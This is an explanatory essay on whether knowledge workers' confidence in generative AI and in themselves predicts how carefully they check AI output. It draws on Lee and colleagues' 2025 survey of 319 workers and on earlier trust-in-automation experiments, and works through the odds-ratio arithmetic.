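# Confidence in AI, self-confidence and whether knowledge workers check AI output

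## The two beliefs and why they might affect checking

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Knowledge workers, whose jobs consist mainly of handling information (analysts, programmers, teachers, lawyers), now use it widely. Its output contains errors, so the person who asked for it usually has to decide how closely to check it. Two beliefs may affect this decision: how well the AI can do the task, and how well the person could do it alone. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers and found that more confidence in the AI was associated with less reported critical thinking, and more self-confidence with more. The idea that the two beliefs have opposite effects is about thirty years older and comes from experiments in which people ran a simulated factory.

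### Deciding about one summary

Suppose an analyst at an insurance company has a 40-page report on customer complaints and a meeting in an hour. She asks a chatbot for a one-page summary, and one line reads "complaints fell by 12 per cent last year". Nothing about the line looks odd. She can paste the summary into her briefing, check the figure against the report first, or put the summary aside and read the report herself.

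A worker's *confidence in AI* is her belief that the chatbot can do a particular task. Her *self-confidence* is her belief that she could do the same task without AI. Both can be high at once, or both low. Her *confidence in evaluation* is her belief that she can judge the AI's output for the task in the course of normal work. This differs from self-confidence. For example, she may be sure that she could write a good summary in a day but quite unsure whether she can tell a good one from a bad one in the ten minutes she has. Her *general trust in AI* is her overall disposition to trust generative AI, whatever the task. A person who likes such tools may still doubt them on a page of actuarial tables.

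These beliefs are distinct from what she does with the output. *Checking* is testing AI output before using it, such as by looking up a source, running code or comparing the output with her own knowledge. *Reliance* is using the output as the basis for her own work or decision. She can do both. For example, she may look up the 12 per cent, find it in the report, and then rely on the summary with good reason.

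Surveys often measure something broader than checking, *reported critical thinking*, which is a worker's own statement that she thought critically about a task done with AI. It includes checking, but some of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed also counted working out their goal before opening the tool, or rewording a prompt until it described what they wanted. These self-reports may also differ from what workers actually did. The finished document can't show whether someone thought critically either, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a worker who reuses AI text without editing it may have judged it carefully first.

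*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting or redoing AI output that is right. If complaints actually fell by 12 per cent in only one region and held steady everywhere else, the analyst overrelies by passing the line on. If the line was right, she underrelies by throwing the summary away and spending her hour rewriting it. Both terms describe the outcome, not what the analyst believes. An analyst who thinks poorly of the chatbot can still overrely on it when she has run out of time, and one who thinks highly of it can skip every check without overrelying on it, because the summary happened to be right.

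Whether it is sensible to skip a check depends on *calibration*, the match between how confident someone is and how often they, or the AI, are right. If a worker is 90 per cent confident in a certain kind of AI summary and nine in ten of those summaries are sound, she is well calibrated, but she will still sometimes accept a bad one.

A summary that is correct but not very good is a harder case. Every figure matches the report, but the points follow the order of the report's chapters, and nothing marks out the two that the meeting is about. The analyst pastes it in because it will do. Lee and colleagues use a definition of overreliance from earlier research, "users accepting incorrect recommendations", and by that definition she has not overrelied, because she accepted nothing incorrect. Her lapse was that she never asked whether the summary served its purpose, and checking the figures would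 not have raised that question. If she had thought about it and decided that a mediocre page was enough for this meeting, there would have been no lapse. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that overreliance is perhaps a special case of a lack of critical thinking. A study that counts only accepted errors will miss cases like this, which probably make up a good deal of office work.

### Trust in industrial machines

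Researchers studied the same problem in pilots, ships' crews and plant operators long before chatbots. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of that research, describes two kinds of failure. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse, which correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance.

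Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Measuring trust is therefore not enough to establish reliance, however often the two move together.

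In their account, calibration is how well trust matches what the machine can do. They add a second property, resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. The analyst might give the chatbot eight out of ten both for summarising a memo and for reconciling two spreadsheets. If it is far better at the memo, her resolution is poor, even if eight is right on average.

Trust is an attitude, so it differs from confidence in AI, which is a belief about one task. The difference may be small in practice. In two experiments with a simulated process-control task, *Trust in automation. Part II* found that operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

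### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray ran the experiments that introduced self-confidence to this research. Lee was then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois (he is not the Lee of the 2025 survey), and Moray chaired his doctoral committee. Their participants operated a computer-simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and the participant could set each to automatic or manual control. Over three days, each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. After every trial, participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale.

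Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each of the two faults. Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the ratings, in which trust on each trial depended on trust on the previous trial, how much the plant had produced, and whether a fault had occurred. Trust alone did not determine whether operators used manual or automatic control. Lee and Moray suggested that operators made this choice by weighing their trust in the controllers against their confidence in running the plant by hand.

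They tested that suggestion next. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with the plant, and the pair published a paper under the same title in 1994. Operators now rated their self-confidence as well as their trust, and Lee recorded how they divided the work with the three automatic controllers. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the controllers. A further experiment with different faults produced the same pattern, and operators' individual biases matched their general attitudes towards automation.

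Those percentages are high, but the two ratings do not account for them alone. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, note that use of the automatic control also depended on its previous use and on the operator's bias. People tend to stay in the mode they are already in, so a model that includes this habit will fit well partly for that reason. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, state the 1994 result carefully, saying that when people's confidence in doing a task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation's ability to do it, they will often forgo the automation.

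### The difference model

In the model, reliance on the automatic controller rises with *T* − *S*, where *T* is the operator's trust in the controller and *S* is her self-confidence, both rated on the same scale. Trust alone predicts little. If two operators both rate the controller at 8, the one who rates herself at 6 will tend to leave it on, and the one who rates herself at 10 will tend to switch it off.

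Gao and Lee modelled this as a process over time. The operator switches from automatic to manual only when *T* − *S* falls below a negative threshold, and switches back only when it rises above a positive threshold of the same size. They set trust to move halfway, on each trial, towards what the operator currently believes about the machine's performance. That step size had fitted trust well in an earlier study of a similar task.

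This example uses invented ratings and a threshold of 1.5, and leaves out random variation. The operator starts in automatic control, and a fault on trials 1 and 2 cuts her estimate of the controller's performance from 8 to 2.

| Trial | Estimate of the controller | *T* | *S* | *T* − *S* | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 | +2 | automatic |
| 1 (fault) | 2 | 5 | 6 | −1 | automatic |
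| 2 (fault) | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | −2.5 | manual |
| 3 (repaired) | 8 | 5.75 | 6 | −0.25 | manual |
| 4 | 8 | 6.88 | 6 | +0.88 | manual |
| 5 | 8 | 7.44 | 6 | +1.44 | manual |
| 6 | 8 | 7.72 | 6 | +1.72 | automatic |

On trial 1 she already trusts herself more than the machine, but she leaves it on. By trials 4 and 5 she trusts the machine more, but she keeps control. The threshold produces this lag. Gao and Lee included it because, in data from 24 people running a later version of the plant, participants spent nearly all of a four-minute trial in a single mode. With the threshold, the model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance across four conditions. However, Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings by searching for a good fit to the same data, so this result is more a description than a prediction.

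The example assumes that the operator can see how well the controller would perform while she runs the plant by hand. In the model, if she can't see this, her estimate of the controller's performance drifts back towards her initial belief. Her estimate of her own skill does the same when the controller is running the plant, because she can observe her skill only by taking the controls.

*T* and *S* are also less separate than the subtraction suggests. Yang and colleagues had 75 adults pick out pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's initial answer had been wrong. Incorrect advice lowered trust by more than correct advice raised it, and the drop was slightly larger when the participant's initial answer had been right. So people seem to judge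 the machine partly against their own performance, and an event that changes one belief may well change the other.

People may also rely too little on automation because they weigh their trust in it against their self-confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, start from the observation that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so that person and alarm together detect less well than the alarm would alone. If people go with whichever they rate higher, this could happen because they trust themselves too much or the alarm too little.

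### What generative AI changes

In the version of the plant that Gao and Lee describe, operators had the definite goal of producing as much orange juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. A summary has no comparable measure of success. Many different summaries would be acceptable and some would be better than others, so a summary can be correct but mediocre.

Faults are also harder to see in AI output than in the plant. A pump that fails to respond affects the plant's output, whereas a wrong figure in a fluent sentence looks like a right one. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) reports that scientists who write code face a similar difficulty, because generated code may be plausible but wrong, the models signal their uncertainty poorly, and a scientist exploring new data often doesn't know what the correct result should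 look like. This matters for the difference model because trust in the plant fell when operators saw a fault. The analyst who pastes in the wrong 12 per cent may never find out. Her confidence in AI may be the reason she doesn't check, and unless she checks, she gets little evidence that could lower it.

The plant operator also faced a different kind of decision, a choice between two modes. Lee and See concede that even in industry this two-way choice is a simplification and that reliance is often a matter of degree. With a chatbot, the decision is mostly about how much to rely on it. The analyst has already used the chatbot and must now decide whether to skim the page, look up the one figure her manager will quote, look up all the figures, or read the report. The people O'Brien and colleagues surveyed had a similar range of options for checking code, from running it once to writing automated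 tests.

For confidence in AI, it seems fairly safe to extend the difference model from using a machine to checking it. If the analyst expects few errors, she has little reason to spend an hour looking for them. Lee's fourth experiment provides some direct evidence, since plant operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. The effect of self-confidence is less straightforward. In the plant, a self-confident operator took over the controls. The nearest equivalent for the analyst is to write the summary herself, which leaves no AI output to check. If she uses the chatbot anyway, knowing the subject makes checking easier, because she can compare each line with what she already knows, and that should lead her to check more. But knowing the subject could also lead her to glance down the page, feel sure that she would have noticed anything wrong, and stop there.

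## How to measure confidence and checking in a survey

To find out which of these happens more often, a researcher needs to measure both checking and each belief. Lee and colleagues based these measures on workers' own accounts of tasks they had done with AI. Earlier studies of how generative AI changes knowledge work were typically controlled experiments on narrow tasks with few participants, whereas this survey collected examples from real jobs in many occupations. But its results depend on what participants remembered, how they understood the questions, and the order of the questions.

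### Who took part and what they described

Lee and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to report using generative AI at work at least once a week. Of the 333 respondents, Lee and colleagues dropped 14 whose written answers showed little effort, which left 319. Participants spent 43 minutes on the survey on average and received £10.

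About 72 per cent of the participants in Lee and colleagues' survey were under 35, and 97 per cent used ChatGPT. The largest occupational group, computing and mathematics, made up less than a fifth of the sample, and no country contributed more than 12 per cent. Everyone had to be fluent in English. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards younger people who are comfortable with technology. The weekly-use requirement probably matters more for a study of confidence, because it excluded anyone who had tried a chatbot, decided it was unreliable and given it up. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people with very low confidence in AI.

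Lee and colleagues asked each participant to describe three occasions on which they had used generative AI at work: one in which the tool created something, one in which it found or handled information, and one in which it gave advice. The order was random, and participants who had no experience of one type could substitute another. For each example, participants wrote down what they wanted to achieve, which tool they used and how they used it, including their prompts, which they could look up in their chat history.

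The 319 participants gave 957 examples. Lee and colleagues removed 11 that were too vague and 11 that were duplicates or did not involve generative AI, and analysed 936 (the subtraction gives 935, a negligible difference). Of these, 374 were about creation, 303 about information and 259 about advice.

The examples are not a random sample of what people do with AI. An analyst who has the chatbot summarise fifty documents a month and asks its advice once would still describe one example of each. She would probably also choose occasions she remembers well, and catching a mistake is easier to remember than pasting in text without checking it. The share of examples in which participants report critical thinking could therefore be quite different from the share across all their AI use, which I'd guess is lower.

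### The confidence ratings

For each example, participants rated three kinds of confidence on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". The self-confidence question was "How confident are you in your ability to do this task without GenAI?" The question about confidence in AI was "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?" For confidence in evaluation, participants rated how confident they were, in the course of their normal work, "in evaluating the output that AI produces for this task". A note reminded them to allow for the time and resources the task required.

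These questions have an advantage over general ones because they concern a task the participant has just described. The reminder about time also helps by tying the third rating to normal working conditions.

The word "do" doesn't specify how well the AI must perform the task. An analyst may be extremely confident that a chatbot can produce a one-page summary but much less confident that every figure in it will be right. One participant may have rated the first and another the second. The survey also measures each belief with a single question, so researchers can't detect a careless answer by comparing it with another. Lee and colleagues point out that self-confidence may be poorly calibrated.

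For each example, participants answered the confidence questions last, after saying whether they had thought critically and explaining why or why not. A participant who had just written that the task did not require critical thinking might rate the AI highly to make that answer look reasonable, while one who had just described catching an error might rate it lower. Part of any association between confidence in AI and reported critical thinking could therefore come from the order of the questions. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by giving half the participants the confidence questions first. The ratings also describe what participants believed after the task, which makes it harder to tell whether confidence causes more or less checking.

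After the three examples, participants rated six statements about their general trust in AI on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Lee and colleagues adapted the statements from an existing scale of people's propensity to trust technology, replacing "technology" with "GenAI". They include "Generally, I trust GenAI" and "I rely on GenAI", so the score mixes trust with reliance, which Lee and See treat as separate. Four more statements, which did not mention AI, measured how much participants tend to reflect on their daily work, for example by asking themselves whether they could have done something better.

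### The question about critical thinking

Lee and colleagues wanted to ask about actions that are signs of critical thinking, because people find it hard to observe and report their own thinking. This is sensible, since the analyst may not remember how carefully she weighed the summary but will probably remember opening the report to look up the 12 per cent.

The main question only partly follows this plan. Participants answered yes or no to whether they had "ever done any reflective/critical thinking" while doing the task with the tool. Only those who answered yes then chose from a list of specific tactics, such as cross-checking the output against other sources or considering whether its claims were consistent with each other. They also described a real example. Those who answered no chose from a list of reasons, such as lack of time, not knowing how to verify the information, or not having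 thought of it.

Asking whether someone has "ever" checked AI output sets a low bar. An analyst who traced every figure to its page would answer yes, and so would one who briefly considered the tone of the second paragraph. The answer also doesn't show whether the check worked. An analyst who looked up the 12 per cent figure in the wrong table and passed it on would still truthfully answer yes. If she produces the same kind of summary every week, she might answer yes because she checked one in March.

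Before any of this, Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking with AI, such as checking the tone of a generated email, verifying code and looking for bias in a data analysis, to help them recognise it in their own work. A programmer who always tests generated code may not otherwise think of this as critical thinking. But the examples probably also increased the number of yes answers, both by widening the definition and by suggesting that a conscientious person does these things. The net effect is unknown, since there was also a smaller pressure to answer no. A yes led to two written answers and a no to only one, which a tired participant could have noticed by their third example.

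If participants understood the question in much the same way throughout, it can still show whether they reported critical thinking more often in some kinds of examples than in others. But it is a poor guide to how carefully they checked AI output.

### Effort and Bloom's taxonomy

Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had changed how much effort critical thinking took. They used Bloom's taxonomy, which Benjamin Bloom and colleagues devised to classify educational goals. It divides thinking into six activities, ordered from simple to complex in the original version. Lee and colleagues chose it because it is well established and has few enough categories to turn easily into survey questions. The examples on the right apply it to the analyst's summary.

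| Activity | Label in the survey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recall | remembering last year's number of complaints |
| Comprehension | Organising or translating ideas | stating the main points of the report |
| Application | Problem solving | using past complaints to plan for a new product |
| Analysis | Breaking down a problem | separating complaints by region and cause |
| Synthesis | Putting together ideas | combining several chapters into one page |
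| Evaluation | Evaluating and quality checking | judging whether the page is accurate and useful |

Participants rated how much effort each activity took compared with doing the task without AI, from "much less effort" to "much more effort", or marked the activity as not relevant. Lee and colleagues converted the ratings into numbers from −2 to +2.

Only evaluation comes close to checking, and less effort in evaluation need not mean less checking. Suppose the analyst reports that evaluating the summary took less effort than usual. The chatbot may have given a page reference for every figure, so that she checked as much as before but faster. Or she may have asked the chatbot to check its own summary, or hardly checked at all. Lee and colleagues list these possibilities and report that participants also occasionally confused less effort in general with less effort in critical thinking, often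 when they were satisfied with the AI's output. Comparing effort with and without AI is also difficult for anyone who has never done the task without it, or last did so two years ago.

Lee and colleagues suggest that future studies ask people to think aloud as they work, or test them on set tasks. Researchers could compare the results of either method with the participants' own accounts.

### The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale

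In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire to measure a person's general tendency to think critically about AI, rather than asking about one task. Across six studies with 1,341 participants in total, they cut 90 candidate statements to 13, discarding those that were redundant, unclear or did not fit with the others. Respondents rate each of the 13 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

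The 13 statements fall into three groups, or factors, and people tend to answer the statements in a group similarly. Five are about verification, such as whether a person often looks at the sources of AI content before relying on it. Four are about motivation to understand how AI works, and four are about reflection on responsible AI, including its effects on society and the environment. The total score is the average of the three group scores.

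The total can therefore be misleading about checking. Someone who scores 2 on verification and 5 on both of the other factors has a total of 4. Someone who scores 5 on verification and 3 on the others has a total of 3.7, although she checks far more. The verification score alone would be a better measure of checking. Even this score includes one statement about whether checking is important, and plenty of people think it is but don't do it.

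The scores are fairly stable. When people answered the questionnaire again after one week, their two total scores had a correlation of 0.70 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). In another group, the correlation after two weeks was 0.65. Although it is obvious which answers look virtuous, people who tend to present themselves in a good light did not score higher (the correlation was 0.01).

Lau and colleagues tested whether the scores predict what people do by giving 191 adults a fact-checking task. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o presented twelve statements, six true and six false. Some came with a link to a relevant page, and others with an irrelevant link, a broken link or none. Participants marked each statement as correct, incorrect or unsure, and afterwards reported how many they had verified and how.

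People with higher scores judged the statements more accurately. Each additional point on the scale was associated with a 6.9 percentage point increase in accuracy, slightly less than one statement in twelve, and the scores accounted for 6 per cent of the variation between participants. The scores predicted verification less well. Each point was associated with an increase of 0.28 on a scale from 0 (verified none) to 4 (verified all), and the scores accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation. Lau and colleagues observed how accurate people's judgements were, but relied on participants' own reports of whether they had looked anything up.

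The association was strongest when the chatbot supplied no useful link. In those cases, each additional point in score was associated with accuracy that was 10.3 percentage points higher. The difference was only 3.5 percentage points when the link was relevant, and that estimate was statistically uncertain. Lau and colleagues interpret this as a sign that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, even though they had been told they didn't need a search engine or another AI tool.

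That may be right, but there are at least two other explanations. High scorers may simply have known more of the answers. Lau and colleagues did not measure prior knowledge, and ten participants mentioned relying on it when asked about their methods. The scoring may also have favoured people willing to commit to an answer. "Unsure" always counted as wrong, whereas a guess of "correct" or "incorrect" would be right about half the time, so a participant who guessed freely without checking anything would outscore a more cautious one.

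The scores were related to several other traits:

- The largest correlation, 0.70, was with a general disposition towards critical thinking. Enjoyment of demanding thought correlated at 0.36 and willingness to revise one's beliefs at 0.20.
- In two separate samples, openness to experience correlated at 0.21 and 0.24, and extraversion at 0.21 both times.
- A tendency towards positive moods correlated at 0.29, and frequency of AI use at 0.26.
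- Positive attitudes towards AI, which include trusting it, correlated at −0.13 in one sample and 0.14 in the other, and the second figure was not statistically significant.

The last result is the most relevant to the effect of confidence, and it gives little support to the idea that people who like and trust AI are generally less critical of it. But the scale measures something close to general trust in AI, not confidence in AI for a particular task. That confidence can vary between tasks while a person's score stays the same, so the scale could usefully accompany the questions that Lee and colleagues asked about each example, but it can't replace them.

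Self-descriptions may also be unreliable more generally. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on a test of it. The correlation was 0.055 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), so people's ratings were almost no guide to their scores. All three studies came from one research programme, the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics, and AI literacy is not the same thing as checking. Still, I would not assume that people who describe themselves as careful checkers actually check carefully.

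### How many people check AI output?

Participants in the 2025 survey reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59 per cent. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reports that only 24 per cent of 2,000 UK workers polled verify an AI answer before proceeding. Censuswide conducted the poll for O'Reilly, which sells training, and an O'Reilly executive recommends in the article that employers invest in structured AI training. O'Reilly benefits from a low figure, though that does not make the figure wrong. The article does not quote the survey question, so 24 per cent could be the share who always verify, who usually do, or who picked verification from a list of possible next steps.

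Lee and colleagues measured reported critical thinking, which is broader than checking, so their higher figure doesn't show that their participants were more careful. In written answers, 114 of the 319 participants (36 per cent) described comparing AI output with outside sources, which is closer to what most people mean by verifying. This is probably an undercount, since people don't mention everything they do, and it is a share of people rather than of examples. Even so, it shows how much the result can change within a single survey depending on what is counted.

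The result also depends on how often people must check to be counted as checking. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33 per cent of members of the public who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click the links in the answer, 37 per cent said they sometimes do, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never do. The share who say they click the links is a third if only "always or often" counts, but 70 per cent if "sometimes" counts too.

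Another Censuswide poll, for the AI company UnlikelyAI, measured how long people spend checking instead of how many people check. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster* reports that employees in large UK organisations spend almost as long checking, verifying or redoing AI output as they spend using AI. This is hard to reconcile with the O'Reilly figure. If only 24 per cent of people checked at all, and everyone used AI for the same amount of time, those who checked would have to spend about four hours checking for every hour of use. More likely the two polls measured different things. The UnlikelyAI figure includes redoing work, which takes much longer than verifying it, and the O'Reilly figure may leave out people who check only now and then.

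It also matters whether a percentage refers to all workers or only to those who use AI. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* reports that 32 per cent of British workers use AI for their job. At that rate of use, if 24 per cent of *all* workers verified AI answers, three in four users did so, but if the 24 per cent refers only to users, about one in four did. The second reading seems more likely, because TechRadar also reports that 39 per cent of employees had acted on AI answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable, which is a larger share than use AI at all in YouGov's survey. But the O'Reilly sample may have contained more AI users.

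Some figures cited in the same discussions measure predictions or opinions rather than past behaviour. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, by Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), 63 people tried an AI system for reviewing research literature, and 22 of them said they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. They were predicting their own behaviour after a short trial in which nothing was at stake. KPMG (2025) found that 40 per cent of people in the UK believe the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, but someone can believe this and still paste in an AI summary without reading it.

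For these reasons, the percentages can't be ranked from careful to careless. An employer who wants to measure checking would do better to ask about a specific act and a fixed number of recent occasions, for example: "Of the last five AI summaries you used at work, for how many did you look up at least one fact in the original?" The answers would still depend on memory and honesty, but an answer of three would mean roughly the same thing from one person to the next. Programmers would need a different question, about whether they ran or tested the code.

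## What the survey of 319 knowledge workers found

The survey found two main associations with reported critical thinking, a negative one for confidence in AI and a positive one for self-confidence. The negative association is much larger and better supported. Lee and colleagues estimated both with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Its results are in log-odds, which are hard to interpret without conversion.

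### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Participants reported critical thinking in 59 per cent of examples, so the odds of it were 0.59 / 0.41, or about 1.44. An even chance has odds of 1, and a 90 per cent chance has odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 for an even chance, about 0.36 for a 59 per cent chance, and negative for any chance below 50 per cent.

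Log-odds are convenient because they have no upper or lower limit. A model can add any number to them and still arrive at a chance between 0 and 100 per cent. With *C* for confidence in AI, *S* for self-confidence and *E* for confidence in evaluation, each rated from 1 to 5, the survey's model is:

log-odds of a yes = personal baseline − 0.69*C* + 0.26*S* + 0.31*E* + other terms

Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. One more point of confidence in AI lowers the log-odds by 0.69, which multiplies the odds by e^−0.69, or about 0.50. This multiplier is called an odds ratio.

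Most participants contributed three examples, and some people will say yes to almost any question about critical thinking. A model that treated these examples as coming from different people would overstate the evidence, so Lee and colleagues gave each participant a separate baseline, which raises or lowers the log-odds of all of that person's examples by the same amount. The coefficients then describe differences between examples from the same person. *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery*, a tutorial on models of this kind, gives a medical equivalent, in which an odds ratio for body mass index compares patients within one hospital.

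### What went with reported critical thinking

The model used 930 of the 936 examples. The other six probably came from the two participants who preferred not to state their gender, since the model has no category for them. The last column below shows what happens to a 59 per cent chance when one predictor changes and everything else stays the same.

| Predictor | Coefficient | p-value | Odds ratio | 59% becomes |
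|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI, per point | −0.69 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Self-confidence, per point | +0.26 | 0.026 | 1.30 | 65% |
| Confidence in evaluation, per point | +0.31 | 0.046 | 1.36 | 66% |
| Tendency to reflect, per standard deviation | +0.52 | below 0.001 | 1.68 | 71% |
| General trust in AI, per standard deviation | −0.01 | 0.967 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Advice task rather than creation | +0.12 | 0.829 | 1.13 | 62% |
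| Information task rather than creation | +0.32 | 0.364 | 1.38 | 66% |

A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if there were really none. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Age, gender and working in an occupation at high risk of automation were not significant either.

The coefficient for reflection is per standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), while the coefficients for confidence are per point on the scale, so they cannot be compared directly.

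The result for general trust is easy to over-read because −0.01 is only what general trust adds once confidence in AI for the task is held fixed. If trusting AI in general makes the analyst more confident in this particular summary, the resulting association is counted under confidence in AI. Lee and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

The table also doesn't rule out that the type of task makes a difference. The coefficient for information tasks is larger than the one for self-confidence, but so uncertain that the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate.

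The positive coefficient for self-confidence is weak evidence that people who know a subject check AI output more, because a participant who only glanced at the output and felt sure could also have answered yes.

### How large the differences are

Suppose the analyst rates both the chatbot and herself at 3 for a summary, and her chance of reporting critical thinking is 59 per cent. If she rated the chatbot at 4 instead, her odds would be 1.44 × 0.50 = 0.72, which is a chance of 0.72 / 1.72, or 42 per cent. If she rated herself at 4 instead, her odds would be 1.44 × 1.30 = 1.87, or 65 per cent. The same calculation gives the rest of the scale:

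| Rating | Chance if only confidence in AI varies | Chance if only self-confidence varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 46% |
| 2 | 74% | 53% |
| 3 | 59% | 59% |
| 4 | 42% | 65% |
| 5 | 27% | 71% |

An odds ratio of 0.50 halves the odds but lowers the probability by less than half. It would reduce a 59 per cent chance to 42 per cent, a fall of less than a third. The size of the fall depends on the starting point, and a 90 per cent chance would drop only to 82 per cent. *Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* warns against reading odds ratios as ratios of probabilities when the outcome occurs in more than 10 per cent of cases, and here it occurs in well over half.

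Offsetting one point of confidence in AI takes about 2.7 points of self-confidence (0.69 / 0.26). If the analyst's rating of the chatbot rises from 3 to 4, her rating of herself would have to rise from 2 to about 4.7 to leave her chance unchanged. One extra point each of self-confidence and confidence in evaluation would fall slightly short, since together they add only 0.57 of the 0.69 needed.

These shifts apply to a given person, and the average shift across a workforce would probably be smaller. *Comparison of predictor approaches for longitudinal binary outcomes* notes that models with personal baselines generally produce larger coefficients than models of population averages. The average shift is smaller because people who almost always or almost never report critical thinking hardly change. A manager who expected a department's figure to drop from 59 to 42 per cent if everyone became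 one point more confident in AI would therefore be overestimating the drop.

Even the reading "for a given person" needs some care, because with so few examples from each participant, the estimates from a model like this also reflect differences between people. Lee and colleagues did not estimate those separately from differences within each person's examples. The figures describe how examples differed, so they don't establish what would happen if someone changed the analyst's mind about the chatbot.

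### How certain the estimates are

The published table gives p-values but no confidence intervals, which would show the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Lee and colleagues fitted seven models with 14 predictors each, and among 98 coefficients a few will look significant by chance. They adjusted these p-values using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure so that, on average, no more than about 5 per cent of the significant results should be false positives. Fifteen coefficients remained significant, so probably at most one of them is a false positive.

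The coefficient for confidence in AI is unlikely to be a chance result. The two positive links are weaker, and the one for confidence in evaluation has a p-value of 0.046, tied for the highest of the fifteen.

The missing confidence intervals can be estimated roughly by reversing the p-value adjustment. The unadjusted p-value for self-confidence must have been about 0.002, which implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.43. For confidence in evaluation it must have been about 0.007, which implies an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.54. Both links are probably positive, but either could be very small.

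The figure of 2.7 points is therefore much less precise than it looks. If the true coefficient for self-confidence is 0.43, it takes about 1.6 points of self-confidence to offset one point of confidence in AI. If the coefficient is 0.09, it takes nearly 8 points, which is more than the scale's four steps allow.

### Comparison with the difference model

In the difference model from the pasteurisation experiments, reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence. If reported critical thinking followed the same rule in reverse, the two coefficients would have opposite signs and equal sizes, such as −0.5 for trust and +0.5 for self-confidence. The survey's coefficients have opposite signs but unequal sizes, at −0.69 and +0.26.

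Suppose the analyst rates her confidence in both the chatbot and herself at 2 for one task and at 5 for another. The difference between the two ratings is zero for both tasks, so the difference model predicts the same behaviour. With the survey's coefficients, if her chance of reporting critical thinking is 59 per cent for the first task, it is 28 per cent for the second.

Lee and colleagues report no formal test of whether the two sizes differ. Readers can't run a proper one from the published table, because the test requires the standard errors of the two estimates and the correlation between them.

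Self-confidence may also matter more than these results suggest. One point of self-confidence may be a smaller step than one point of confidence in AI. Careless or inconsistent answers tend to shrink a coefficient, so if people rate themselves less reliably than they rate the AI, the self-confidence coefficient will shrink more. And people who trusted themselves far more than the chatbot may have done the task without it, so that task would not be in the survey.

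### Does self-confidence weaken the effect of confidence in AI?

Some later accounts of the survey suggest that self-confidence affects how strongly confidence in AI is linked to critical thinking. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, writes that the link between trust in AI's capability and critical thinking "was moderated by self-confidence". This would mean that confidence in AI goes with a large drop in critical thinking among people who doubt themselves and a small drop among people who don't.

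To detect this, a model needs an interaction term, which multiplies the two ratings together and gives the product its own coefficient. The table that Lee and colleagues published has no such term. Their model assumes that one more point of confidence in AI halves the odds at every level of self-confidence. For the same analyst, it gives:

| Self-confidence | Chance with confidence in AI at 3 | Chance with confidence in AI at 4 |
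|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 30% |
| 3 | 59% | 42% |
| 5 | 71% | 55% |

The chance drops by 16 or 17 percentage points in every row. Self-confident workers start higher, but their drop is about as large. The survey doesn't support the conclusion, which a manager who had read about moderation might draw, that experienced, self-assured staff can safely think highly of the chatbot. It doesn't rule moderation out either, since the published results contain no test of it.

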